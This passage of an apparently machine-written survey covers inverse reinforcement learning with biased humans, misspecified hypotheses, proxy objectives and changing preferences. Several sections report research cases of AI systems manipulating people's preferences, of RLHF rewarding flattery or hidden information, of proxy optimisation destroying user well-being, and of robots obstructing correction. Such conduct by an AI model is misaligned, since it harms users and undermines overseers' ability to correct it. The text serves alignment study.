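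A standard IRL algorithm can explain driving over ice only as noise or as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues let one fit a bonus for ice along with the noise level and the discount factor. Its best reconstruction was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Their own method recovered the habits of simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, from about 12 minutes of driving each. It was worse at recovering habits involving dangerous objects in a simpler grid world. The penalty for hitting a parked car there is so large that drivers watch for parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving reveals little about those habits. The researchers also gave the method the drivers' objective, so they have yet to test whether it can infer the objective and the habits together.

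Each of these models covers one or two failings. The method in *More Than Irrational* uses fewer than 100 steps of navigation to estimate how limited a simulated person's memory is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, consider someone who is still learning the task and whose early actions are therefore poor evidence of what they want. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring this person's objective and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

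### Biases learned from examples

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but an assistant that models only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes such an assistant deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

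They instead learn the person's planner (in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense) from examples, using a neural network that takes in a maze and its rewards and outputs a probability for each action. They can train the network until its output matches the person's behaviour if the rewards are known, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Given the impossibility theorem, this needs some further assumption. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way in all similar mazes, and each of their two algorithms adds a second assumption. The first assumes that the rewards in some mazes are known. It learns the planner from 7,000 of these mazes and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second has no known rewards and instead assumes that people are roughly rational. It starts with a network trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, and then adjusts the planner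 and the rewards together.

The researchers tested both algorithms on twelve simulated people: one optimal, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. They measured how much of the available reward an assistant would collect if it acted on the inferred objective. The algorithm with known rewards averaged 89.5% and the other 86.4%. The same network averaged 79.7% when trained to assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour and 67.0% when trained to assume optimal behaviour.

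The network is only an approximate planner, however. For the optimal person, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses more than learning the biases gains, but their full results are more favourable to learning than this suggests. The exact algorithm, which assumed optimal behaviour, did well with people who had biases but made no random errors. It recovered only 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal person, and its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, well below both learned planners.

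### Habits and lapses

Someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the assistant already knows that this person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that people choose a whole policy, with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected reward:

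P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Each observed action now changes the probabilities of the policies, which changes the predictions for later days. Suppose there are three equally good routes. With the prior that Laidlaw and Dragan use in their main experiments, the predicted probability of route A is 33% at first, 75% after the person has taken it once, and 91% after they have taken it four times.

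They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, although it had not been trained on human play and had under three minutes of each game to adapt. An assistant trained with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human than an assistant trained with the Boltzmann model did. Giving that assistant a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, even though the model is meant to adapt to the person.

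Habit should also affect what an assistant infers about an unknown objective, a case Laidlaw and Dragan left to future work. Suppose a person choosing between two routes picks the one they prefer 73% of the time, and an assistant that starts with even odds sees them take route A on four days. If the four choices are independent, the odds that the person prefers A rise to about 53 to 1. If the person chose once and then stuck to the habit, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, however many days the assistant watches. An assistant that ignores habit would therefore become far too confident, much like one that assumes too high a β.

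A simpler change is to let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes it a function of the state, so that a person can be reliable in easy situations and erratic in hard ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate β for each human judgement used in RLHF. A language model estimates the probability that a known bias affected the judgement, and a high estimate gives a β close to 0, which gives the judgement little weight. The correct answer can then win even if three out of four people fall for a bias, provided that each correct judgement gets more than three times the weight of a biased one.

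Horter and colleagues simulated this case with questions from a test of cognitive biases. A small language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with their method raised this to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β lowered it to about 1.7% because the model learned the majority's mistake. The gains depended on how well the language model acting as judge recognised each bias. The improvement over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but was at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The information about which human judgements are mistakes therefore comes from the judge rather than from the people. This is reasonable for questions of probability, which have right answers. When the question is what someone values, it would let a language model overrule them,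 and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### When irrationality helps

It would be natural to expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan and colleagues found that this is often false. They start from the standard equation for rational planning, the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

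Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of irrationality. Replacing the maximum with a softer version gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness. In tests on small random problems with 64 possible objectives, the assistant was always told which kind of person it was observing. For every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some setting where the assistant learned more than it did from a rational person.

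Chan and colleagues' driving example shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever speed they prefer, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about their objective. A driver who plans three steps ahead swings off the road to overtake if they like speed, and merges if they care less about it. With four possible objectives, an assistant that learned nothing would have had a loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true objective) of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The loss was 1.383 after watching the far-sighted driver and 0.690 after watching the short-sighted one, and the second figure is about what narrowing four possibilities down to two would give. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the objective while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

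To learn more from these biased people than from a rational person, the assistant needs a precise model of them. An assistant that treated them as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A roughly correct model avoided much of this damage. In many cases, an assistant did better than with the Boltzmann model when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or even when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These comparisons also assume that the rational person isn't trying to teach the assistant. A far-sighted driver who knew that an assistant was watching could deliberately show their preferred speed without leaving the road.

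### Plans within plans

In Russell's example, an essay writer settles on the introduction before choosing any words, working through a hierarchy of commitments that runs down to single keystrokes. At any moment people are partway through several overlapping hierarchies of this kind, and they can drop any of the commitments. An observer can infer nothing about the writer's goals from a keystroke without knowing which word and essay it belongs to. Russell concludes that a machine probably needs to know a good deal about these hierarchies to understand human actions at all.

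*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models a person who chooses between single actions and "options", ready-made routines such as driving to work. A taxi driver whose workplace is next door to a passenger's destination may drive to work and go on from there because that route is familiar. Standard IRL would treat the detour as evidence that the driver likes the streets along it. Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists every sequence of actions and options that could have produced the observed route and adds up their probabilities. After five simulated trips, it assigned the true objective a probability of 0.55, while the standard method assigned it less than 0.03. The only information the algorithm had in advance about the driver's routines was that there were at most three and that each led to one of 16 places.

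They also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to an assigned target. After seeing a player's first few clicks, the algorithm had to pick which of two articles was the target. Adding routines for reaching well-known pages such as "United States" raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. The gain is modest, and an earlier method that used the text of the articles did better. The number of possible explanations for a path also grows exponentially with the number of landmarks it passes through. If a routine could have reached each of m landmarks from n places, there are n^m explanations, or 10,000 for n = 10 and m = 4. To keep the calculation manageable, Cundy and Filan left out games in which a player clicked the "back" button. Those are the games in which people visibly changed their minds, so the test provides little evidence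 about the abandoned commitments in Russell's account.

Later methods avoid listing all the possibilities. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses cues in the latest situation to suggest likely goals, then weights each goal by how well plans for reaching it explain the actions so far. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of human model, including whether to represent the person's beliefs as well as their goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to inferring a plan. It assumes that the demonstrator plans with limited computation, and infers from a few demonstrations of a task a short program that sets out the subgoals and their order. A robot can learn from this program how someone does a task, but not how much they care about it compared with everything else.

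### Better predictions, worse objectives

The most accurate general predictors of human choices are now language models trained on psychology experiments. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and it outperformed the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that Centaur predicts behaviour in tasks outside its training data, though with some loss of interpretability. *Not Even Wrong* criticises Centaur for modelling behaviour without cognition.

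The objection matters for assistance because inferring a person's objective with Bayes' rule requires the probability of an action under each objective the person might have. Centaur predicts what people do given whatever goals they had in the experiment. An engineer could describe a different goal in the prompt and see how the predictions change, but Centaur's accuracy in the original experiments would not show that the new predictions are right. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, which may be easier to use. GeCCo has a language model write cognitive models as short programs with explicit parameters, and these match or beat Centaur. An assistant could infer the parameters from a person's behaviour and so learn what the person wants, as long as the parameter labelled "preference" really represents that.

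Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to lead to better inference. They argue that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the objective is known, inferring the right objective with it will be impossible. The appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper contains a counterexample. These are the results for the simulated person who behaved optimally:

| Planner used for inference | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes | Available reward recovered |
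|---|---|---|
| Exact, assuming optimal behaviour | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned, starting from rational behaviour | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The best predictor of actions was nearly useless for inferring what the person wanted. It recovered the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the network had learned to predict actions without using the rewards, like one of the degenerate planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The exact planner found the right objective even though it predicted only a quarter of the actions. Its low prediction score is probably due in part to ties, since several actions are often equally good in these mazes.

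Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about their values.

Some evidence from real people suggests that better prediction of behaviour can help infer goals. Routines improved both the fit to Wikispeedia players' clicks and the guesses about their targets. In Lunar Lander, human models closer to players' actual behaviour gave better estimates of where they were trying to land. Both studies could score these inferences because the game set the goal, so neither shows whether better prediction would help infer goals that people choose for themselves.

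## When the true objective is not among the machine's hypotheses

In the Wikispeedia test, the algorithm chose between two articles, one of which was always the player's target. An assistant outside a game has no guarantee that the person's true objective is among its hypotheses. If its prior gives that objective zero probability, nothing the person does can raise it. The assistant will still learn from the person's behavior, and can become confident in a false objective.

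Suppose a robot carries coffee to someone's desk. It assumes that this person wants the cup either well away from a laptop or low over the table. In fact they want to keep coffee off their clothes. There are three routes:

| Route | Value if the laptop matters | Value if the table matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Away from the person | 0.5 | 0 |

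The person steers the robot along the third route every time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 5, someone who cared about the laptop would do this 7.5% of the time, and someone who cared about the table 0.7% of the time. Both explanations are poor, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these probabilities, which is about 11 to 1. After three trips, the odds in favour of the laptop are over 1,400 to 1.

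*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. An assistant that tracks uncertainty only across its hypotheses works out which one is most likely to be right, but never considers whether all of them are wrong. The same gap can affect whether a machine obeys an order to stop. Russell wanted "safety margins" for this case in 2017, and how large they need to be depends on how much harm an omission from the hypotheses can do.

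### What an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. In the paper's model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot raises this proxy as far as it can.

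Take two attributes and one budget. A company that recommends videos cares about clicks, c, and its users' well-being, w. Users' limited attention means that c + w can be at most 4, and the total value is

U = (1 − 2^(−c)) + (1 − 2^(−w)).

Each extra unit of either attribute adds half as much value as the unit before, and each further unit lost costs twice as much. The company starts with no clicks and tells its system to maximise them:

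| Clicks | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The system does good at first, so the company could easily conclude that the objective is sound. But clicks can never add more than 1 to the total, while the loss of well-being keeps doubling.

Two conditions produce this result. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if, among other things, each attribute brings less utility per unit of resources as it grows. If the company valued clicks and well-being at a constant 1 per unit, the total would stay at 4 however far the system went. The second is that some omitted attribute can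 fall far enough. If well-being could not drop below 0, the company would end up at 0.94, where it began.

Their Theorem 2 shows that, under the first condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that rises continuously with the attributes it includes, whatever route the robot takes. If the first condition fails, a robot can optimise at least one proxy without this happening.

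Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is milder than the theorem because the loss is bounded. A recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with a total of about 14.1, with 7.07 of each and zero of the other two. Utility rises and then falls, as in the table above, but the limit on squares prevents any attribute from falling below −10.

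The robot in this model has a fixed objective. Assistance games are meant to avoid this by making the robot uncertain about the objective, but uncertainty does not help if all the robot's hypotheses omit the same thing. For example, an assistant might be unsure how much the company values clicks but have no hypothesis in which well-being matters. It would then act on an average of its hypotheses, which also depends only on clicks.

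### Limited impact and repeated updates

One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the named attributes correctly at the current level of the others. If the company starts with no clicks and a well-being of 2, half its budget is unused, and the system can safely raise clicks to 2 and the total from 0.75 to 1.50. If it starts with a well-being of 4, the budget is already fully used and the system can do nothing, even though trading some well-being for clicks would help. The remedy is hard to apply in practice because the system must leave unchanged many things that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build.

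The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot could destroy a vast amount of well-being for one extra click before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the named ones. The person names the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. At the company's starting point, spending a little more of the budget on clicks is worth 16 times as much as spending it on well-being, so the company should ask for clicks. It should stop at 2 of each, where a little more spending on either is worth the same. If it next checks after clicks have passed 4, it is worse off than when it started, so the guarantee holds only if the robot works slowly relative to how often the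 person checks.

With many attributes, this procedure can stall before reaching the best state. Combining the remedies makes utility converge to its maximum. At each step, the person names the attributes that currently bring the most and the least utility per unit, and the robot trades between them while holding everything else constant. However, the robot never discovers what its objective left out, so the person must notice every attribute that matters and know how much they care about it at that moment. The robot must also not obstruct the updates.

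Writing objectives more carefully is unlikely to remove the need for such remedies. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares stated rewards with contracts, which cannot cover every situation, and treats the gaps as fundamental rather than as the result of poor engineering. People who work under contracts also weigh the consequences of doing things their community considers wrong, and the paper argues that machines will need to do the same. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. In its model, the designer's proxy reflects the true reward but not the particular environment where the agent will act.

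### Reading a stated objective in context

A proxy reflects the environment its designer had in mind, and a machine can use this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only those kinds of terrain. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function does not penalise. If the robot took the function literally, it would drive straight into the lava.

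Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence. It assumes that she was likely to choose a function if it led to good behaviour in her test environment:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w is a candidate for what she really wants, and ξ is the path that a robot following w̃ would take on her test map. φ(ξ) lists the features of that path, such as the amount of grass it crosses, and β now measures Alice's reliability as a designer. Her map has no lava, so the robot would have taken the same path whatever weight she put on lava. Her not mentioning lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

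This uncertainty does not keep the robot out of the lava if the robot maximises expected reward. If it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 on lava equally likely, the average is 0, so it still drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

In the experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simpler trials, where the robot had a lava detector, the robot using the new method avoided the lava that the literal robot crossed. It also handled a case where lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another, by going to a target that both sensors identified.

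In the harder trials, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer had fitted a reward directly to those numbers, the robot still mostly avoided lava, because some of the plausible reward functions happened to penalise cells that looked like lava. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had only the categories dirt, grass and target, because it was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

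Inverse reward design thus provides the kind of safety margin Russell asked for, but a crude one, because worst-case planning makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. It also can't make up for what Alice left out of her reward function unless the robot's prior includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those three numbers would express what Alice wants.

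Two later methods have the same limit. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as independent evidence. Using several environments makes it more likely that one of them contains the awkward case. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance.

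### Noticing that nothing fits

An assistant cannot assign probability to an objective it cannot represent, but it can detect that the objectives it can represent explain the person's behaviour badly. Bobu and colleagues do this by treating β as unknown too, so the robot keeps a joint probability over θ and β. A high β fits best if some θ explains the person's behaviour, and a low β fits best if none does, because the person then seems to act at random.

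In the coffee example, let β be either 5 or 0, with equal prior probability. At β = 0, the person takes each route with probability one third, whatever they want. After three trips, the robot gives β = 0 a probability of 99.4% and puts the chance that the person cares about the laptop at 50.3%. This is very close to its prior, whereas the robot with a fixed β was nearly certain.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with twelve people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred a high β for the right objective from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. It had no feature for distance from a person's body, so when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it spread its probability over all the objectives at the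 lowest values of β.

The same group developed a faster version for people who push the arm while it moves. It compares the effort in a push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup slightly is probably not about height, so the robot learns little about height from it. In a study with another twelve people, the method brought the robot's movements closer to the intended ones when the corrections concerned a missing feature, and made no significant difference when the robot already had the right feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

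This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still does not learn what the person wanted, so the person may have to make the same correction on every trip. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Asking seems a much safer default, because a push the robot cannot explain may concern something it is about to damage.

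The signal can also be wrong in both directions. When participants started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and from those the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. In another test the robot had the right feature, distance from the table, but people lowered the cup gradually while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, although all twelve together pointed to the right objective. More generally, β may be low because an objective is missing or because the human model is wrong, for example when someone has a strong habit or a false belief, and this method cannot distinguish between these causes.

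### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Once an assistant knows that something is missing, someone or something must supply it. Several recent systems use language for this, though some only make better use of an existing list of features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model decides which of five features of a robot's movement an instruction refers to, so that the robot does not learn from accidental patterns in the others. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that people have not shown clearly what they want there. It then tells people which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. Neither method helps with a feature missing from the list.

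*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the list of features change during use. The person's spoken or written corrections determine the features, and their demonstrations determine the weights. The coffee drinker could say "keep it away from me", but only if they realise that the robot needs to be told.

A language model can also propose preferences that a person has not stated. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model suggests what someone might prefer, and the system weighs these suggestions against the person's actions. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) build this idea into the assistance game by replacing the fixed θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow and shrink during a conversation.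 A language model proposes goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

One of their tests measured how well the method ranks candidate answers separately from how well the language model generates them. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method ranked a correct answer first whenever the candidates included one. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% a model achieved by answering directly. These were general questions rather than users' goals, and the language models were small, so a stronger one would probably do better. Still, the drop shows that almost all the difficulty in this test was in generating the right hypothesis.

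*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses a handful of proposed intentions to decide whether to ask the user a question. The assistant simulates the answer a user with each intention would give, estimates how much better it could then act, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify the question. In a simulated household, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Without examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied about 50%. The users were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy prior over intentions may not be available.

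Language models mostly shift the problem from what engineers leave out to what the model leaves out. They are still useful, since almost any current model would suggest that people dislike having coffee spilled on them, without an engineer having to think of it first. But if the model proposes five intentions, every other intention has a probability of zero until the model proposes it. If all five lack the same concern and recommend the same action, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant will calculate that asking has no benefit, and it will act without asking. The omission is also harder to find, because nobody can list what a language model would never suggest, whereas an engineer can read a list of three features and see that the person's body is not on it. People with unusual wishes are probably most at risk, because a model's guesses draw on what people commonly want.

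A check for misfit would therefore still be useful, and the system by Ma and colleagues has the beginnings of one. When it compares two candidate goals and finds both equally unlikely, both lose, so in principle every candidate can fall below the threshold for action and prompt more conversation. But Bobu and colleagues' warning is especially relevant here. A richer set of hypotheses is more likely to contain one that explains any single thing a person does, so the assistant may need many varied observations to tell that all its hypotheses are wrong.

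## Preferences that change and people who disagree

The basic game also assumes that the person has a single objective θ that never changes and that nobody else's objective counts. An assistant relies on both assumptions even if its hypotheses include everything a person could want. But people change their minds, and most machines affect more than one person. In either case, the assistant has several objectives and no obvious way to combine them.

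An assistant that assumes θ is fixed is slow to detect a change in preferences. In the earlier example, a person prefers A to B but picks it only 73% of the time. After 100 choices, the person has picked A about 46 more times than B. If the preference then reverses, the assistant needs roughly another 100 choices before it stops favouring A. A different assistant could detect the change sooner, but someone would still have to decide which round's preferences count, even if its algorithm had guarantees for preferences that vary from round to round.

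### Earlier and later selves

Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him make a binding decision now to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. Fernando likes the idea, but he expects that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. An assistant that manages his finances has to follow his present preference, follow his future one, or find a compromise, which Russell calls serving "some time-averaged H".

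Pettigrew, a philosopher, worked out such a compromise in the finished book, published in 2020. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who share the consequences of a decision. The value of an option a is then

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_i w_i U_i(a, s)

where U_i is the utility function of self i, the weights w_i add up to 1, and P(s | a) is the probability that the present self gives to outcome s. Suppose that signing up is worth 6 to the present Fernando and −4 to the retired one, compared with not signing. If the present self has weight w, he should sign when 6w > 4(1 − w), that is, when w is above 0.4.

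Pettigrew offers some guidance on how to set w. In his 2021 summary for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that we owe future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, and past selves some weight if we benefit from their sacrifices. The present self may count for a bit more. He concedes that this leaves a wide range of possible weights. In the book, he adds that selves who resemble the present one psychologically deserve more weight, which favours signing.

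Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, responds by reversing the case. In the published version, the retired Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity later. The resemblance argument implies that she should commit her future self to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to side with the retired Fernanda, whose values are better. Pettigrew's formula allows either answer because it accepts any weights. A person can still make up their own mind, but an assistant needs specific weights, and whoever supplies them decides which self it sides with.

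The weights also mean nothing until the selves' utilities are on a common scale. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, can be expressed on different scales that are equally correct. Doubling all the retired Fernando's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged but raises the threshold for signing from 0.4 to 0.57.

Some decisions change what a person will later value. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values well, or join the police, which would frustrate them. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. An adviser who cared only about her later satisfaction would recommend the police, and a machine that reasoned this way would have an incentive to change people's values.

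### The incentive to change people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of nagging her about her diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but when she made the request she might have been horrified by that outcome.

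Their formal model extends the usual step-by-step decision problem. It has states s and actions a as before, and adds a set Θ of "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two rules connect them:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of the world *and* of the person's next cognitive state.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

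In an assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, are hidden but fixed. Here θ can change, and the machine's actions influence how it changes. The same person can also score the same step differently under different values of θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a machine shows him some, he scores it −100. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further round +100. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A machine that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective, because they usually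 count each click as it happens.

If the gain were smaller, the machine would still convert Bob, but only with a longer plan. If the converted Bob scored each helping at +1, the plan would need 102 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible, predictable change between them. A machine that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the unchanged person could have.

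A shorter planning horizon protects Bob but creates other problems. Clickbait gets a high score immediately but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A machine that plans only one step ahead recommends it every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because of the lost trust. No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Eight definitions of alignment

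Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of what an aligned machine should maximise when preferences can change:

| Definition | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The machine converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The machine converts Bob even sooner, since his early objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The machine can freeze early preferences, or lead people into lives they come to hate |
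| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The machine chooses clickbait and can do less |
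| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone must choose, and the machine may still lead the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Initial reward is not safe, even though a machine that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to alter them. In Carroll and colleagues' version of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves Derek's initial preferences urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he now scores every step −10. If such a machine first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and if he happens to recover, it converts him again.

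Final reward matters because Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles it. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can be rewarded for anything that makes them approve by then, including flattery and hiding information.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is expected total reward as scored by θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it cannot improve for some θ without making it worse for another. This is a stricter relative of the guarantee that an assistant does no harm on average. Here no version of the person may lose, so each has a veto. A tutor whose pupils would be glad of its help both before and after might pass. In Bob's case only inaction does, because the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories at all.

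Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a cleverer ninth definition could succeed: two situations can have the same mathematics even though we would judge them differently. If the machine instead offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates until he can play and loves afterwards, the scores are the same as before, but many people would now want the machine to go ahead. No rule based only on the scores can approve the lessons and forbid the conspiracy theories.

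The missing information probably concerns how a change comes about and what the person thinks of being changed in that way. Someone might welcome being persuaded by a good argument but resent being worn down. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such attitudes only indirectly. It also measures influence against what would have happened without the machine, which is hard to establish for a system that everyone already uses. Their examples are tiny and assume complete knowledge of the preferences a person could have and how those preferences change. That assumption strengthens the negative result, since even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences would not determine which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

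### People who are still finding out

People's preferences can seem to change when they are only discovering what they like, as when someone tries several layouts for a desk. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help a person whose tastes are fixed but who has to discover them. In the standard multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the assistant decides which option to take, and the person then sees how good it was, but the assistant sees only the suggestions.

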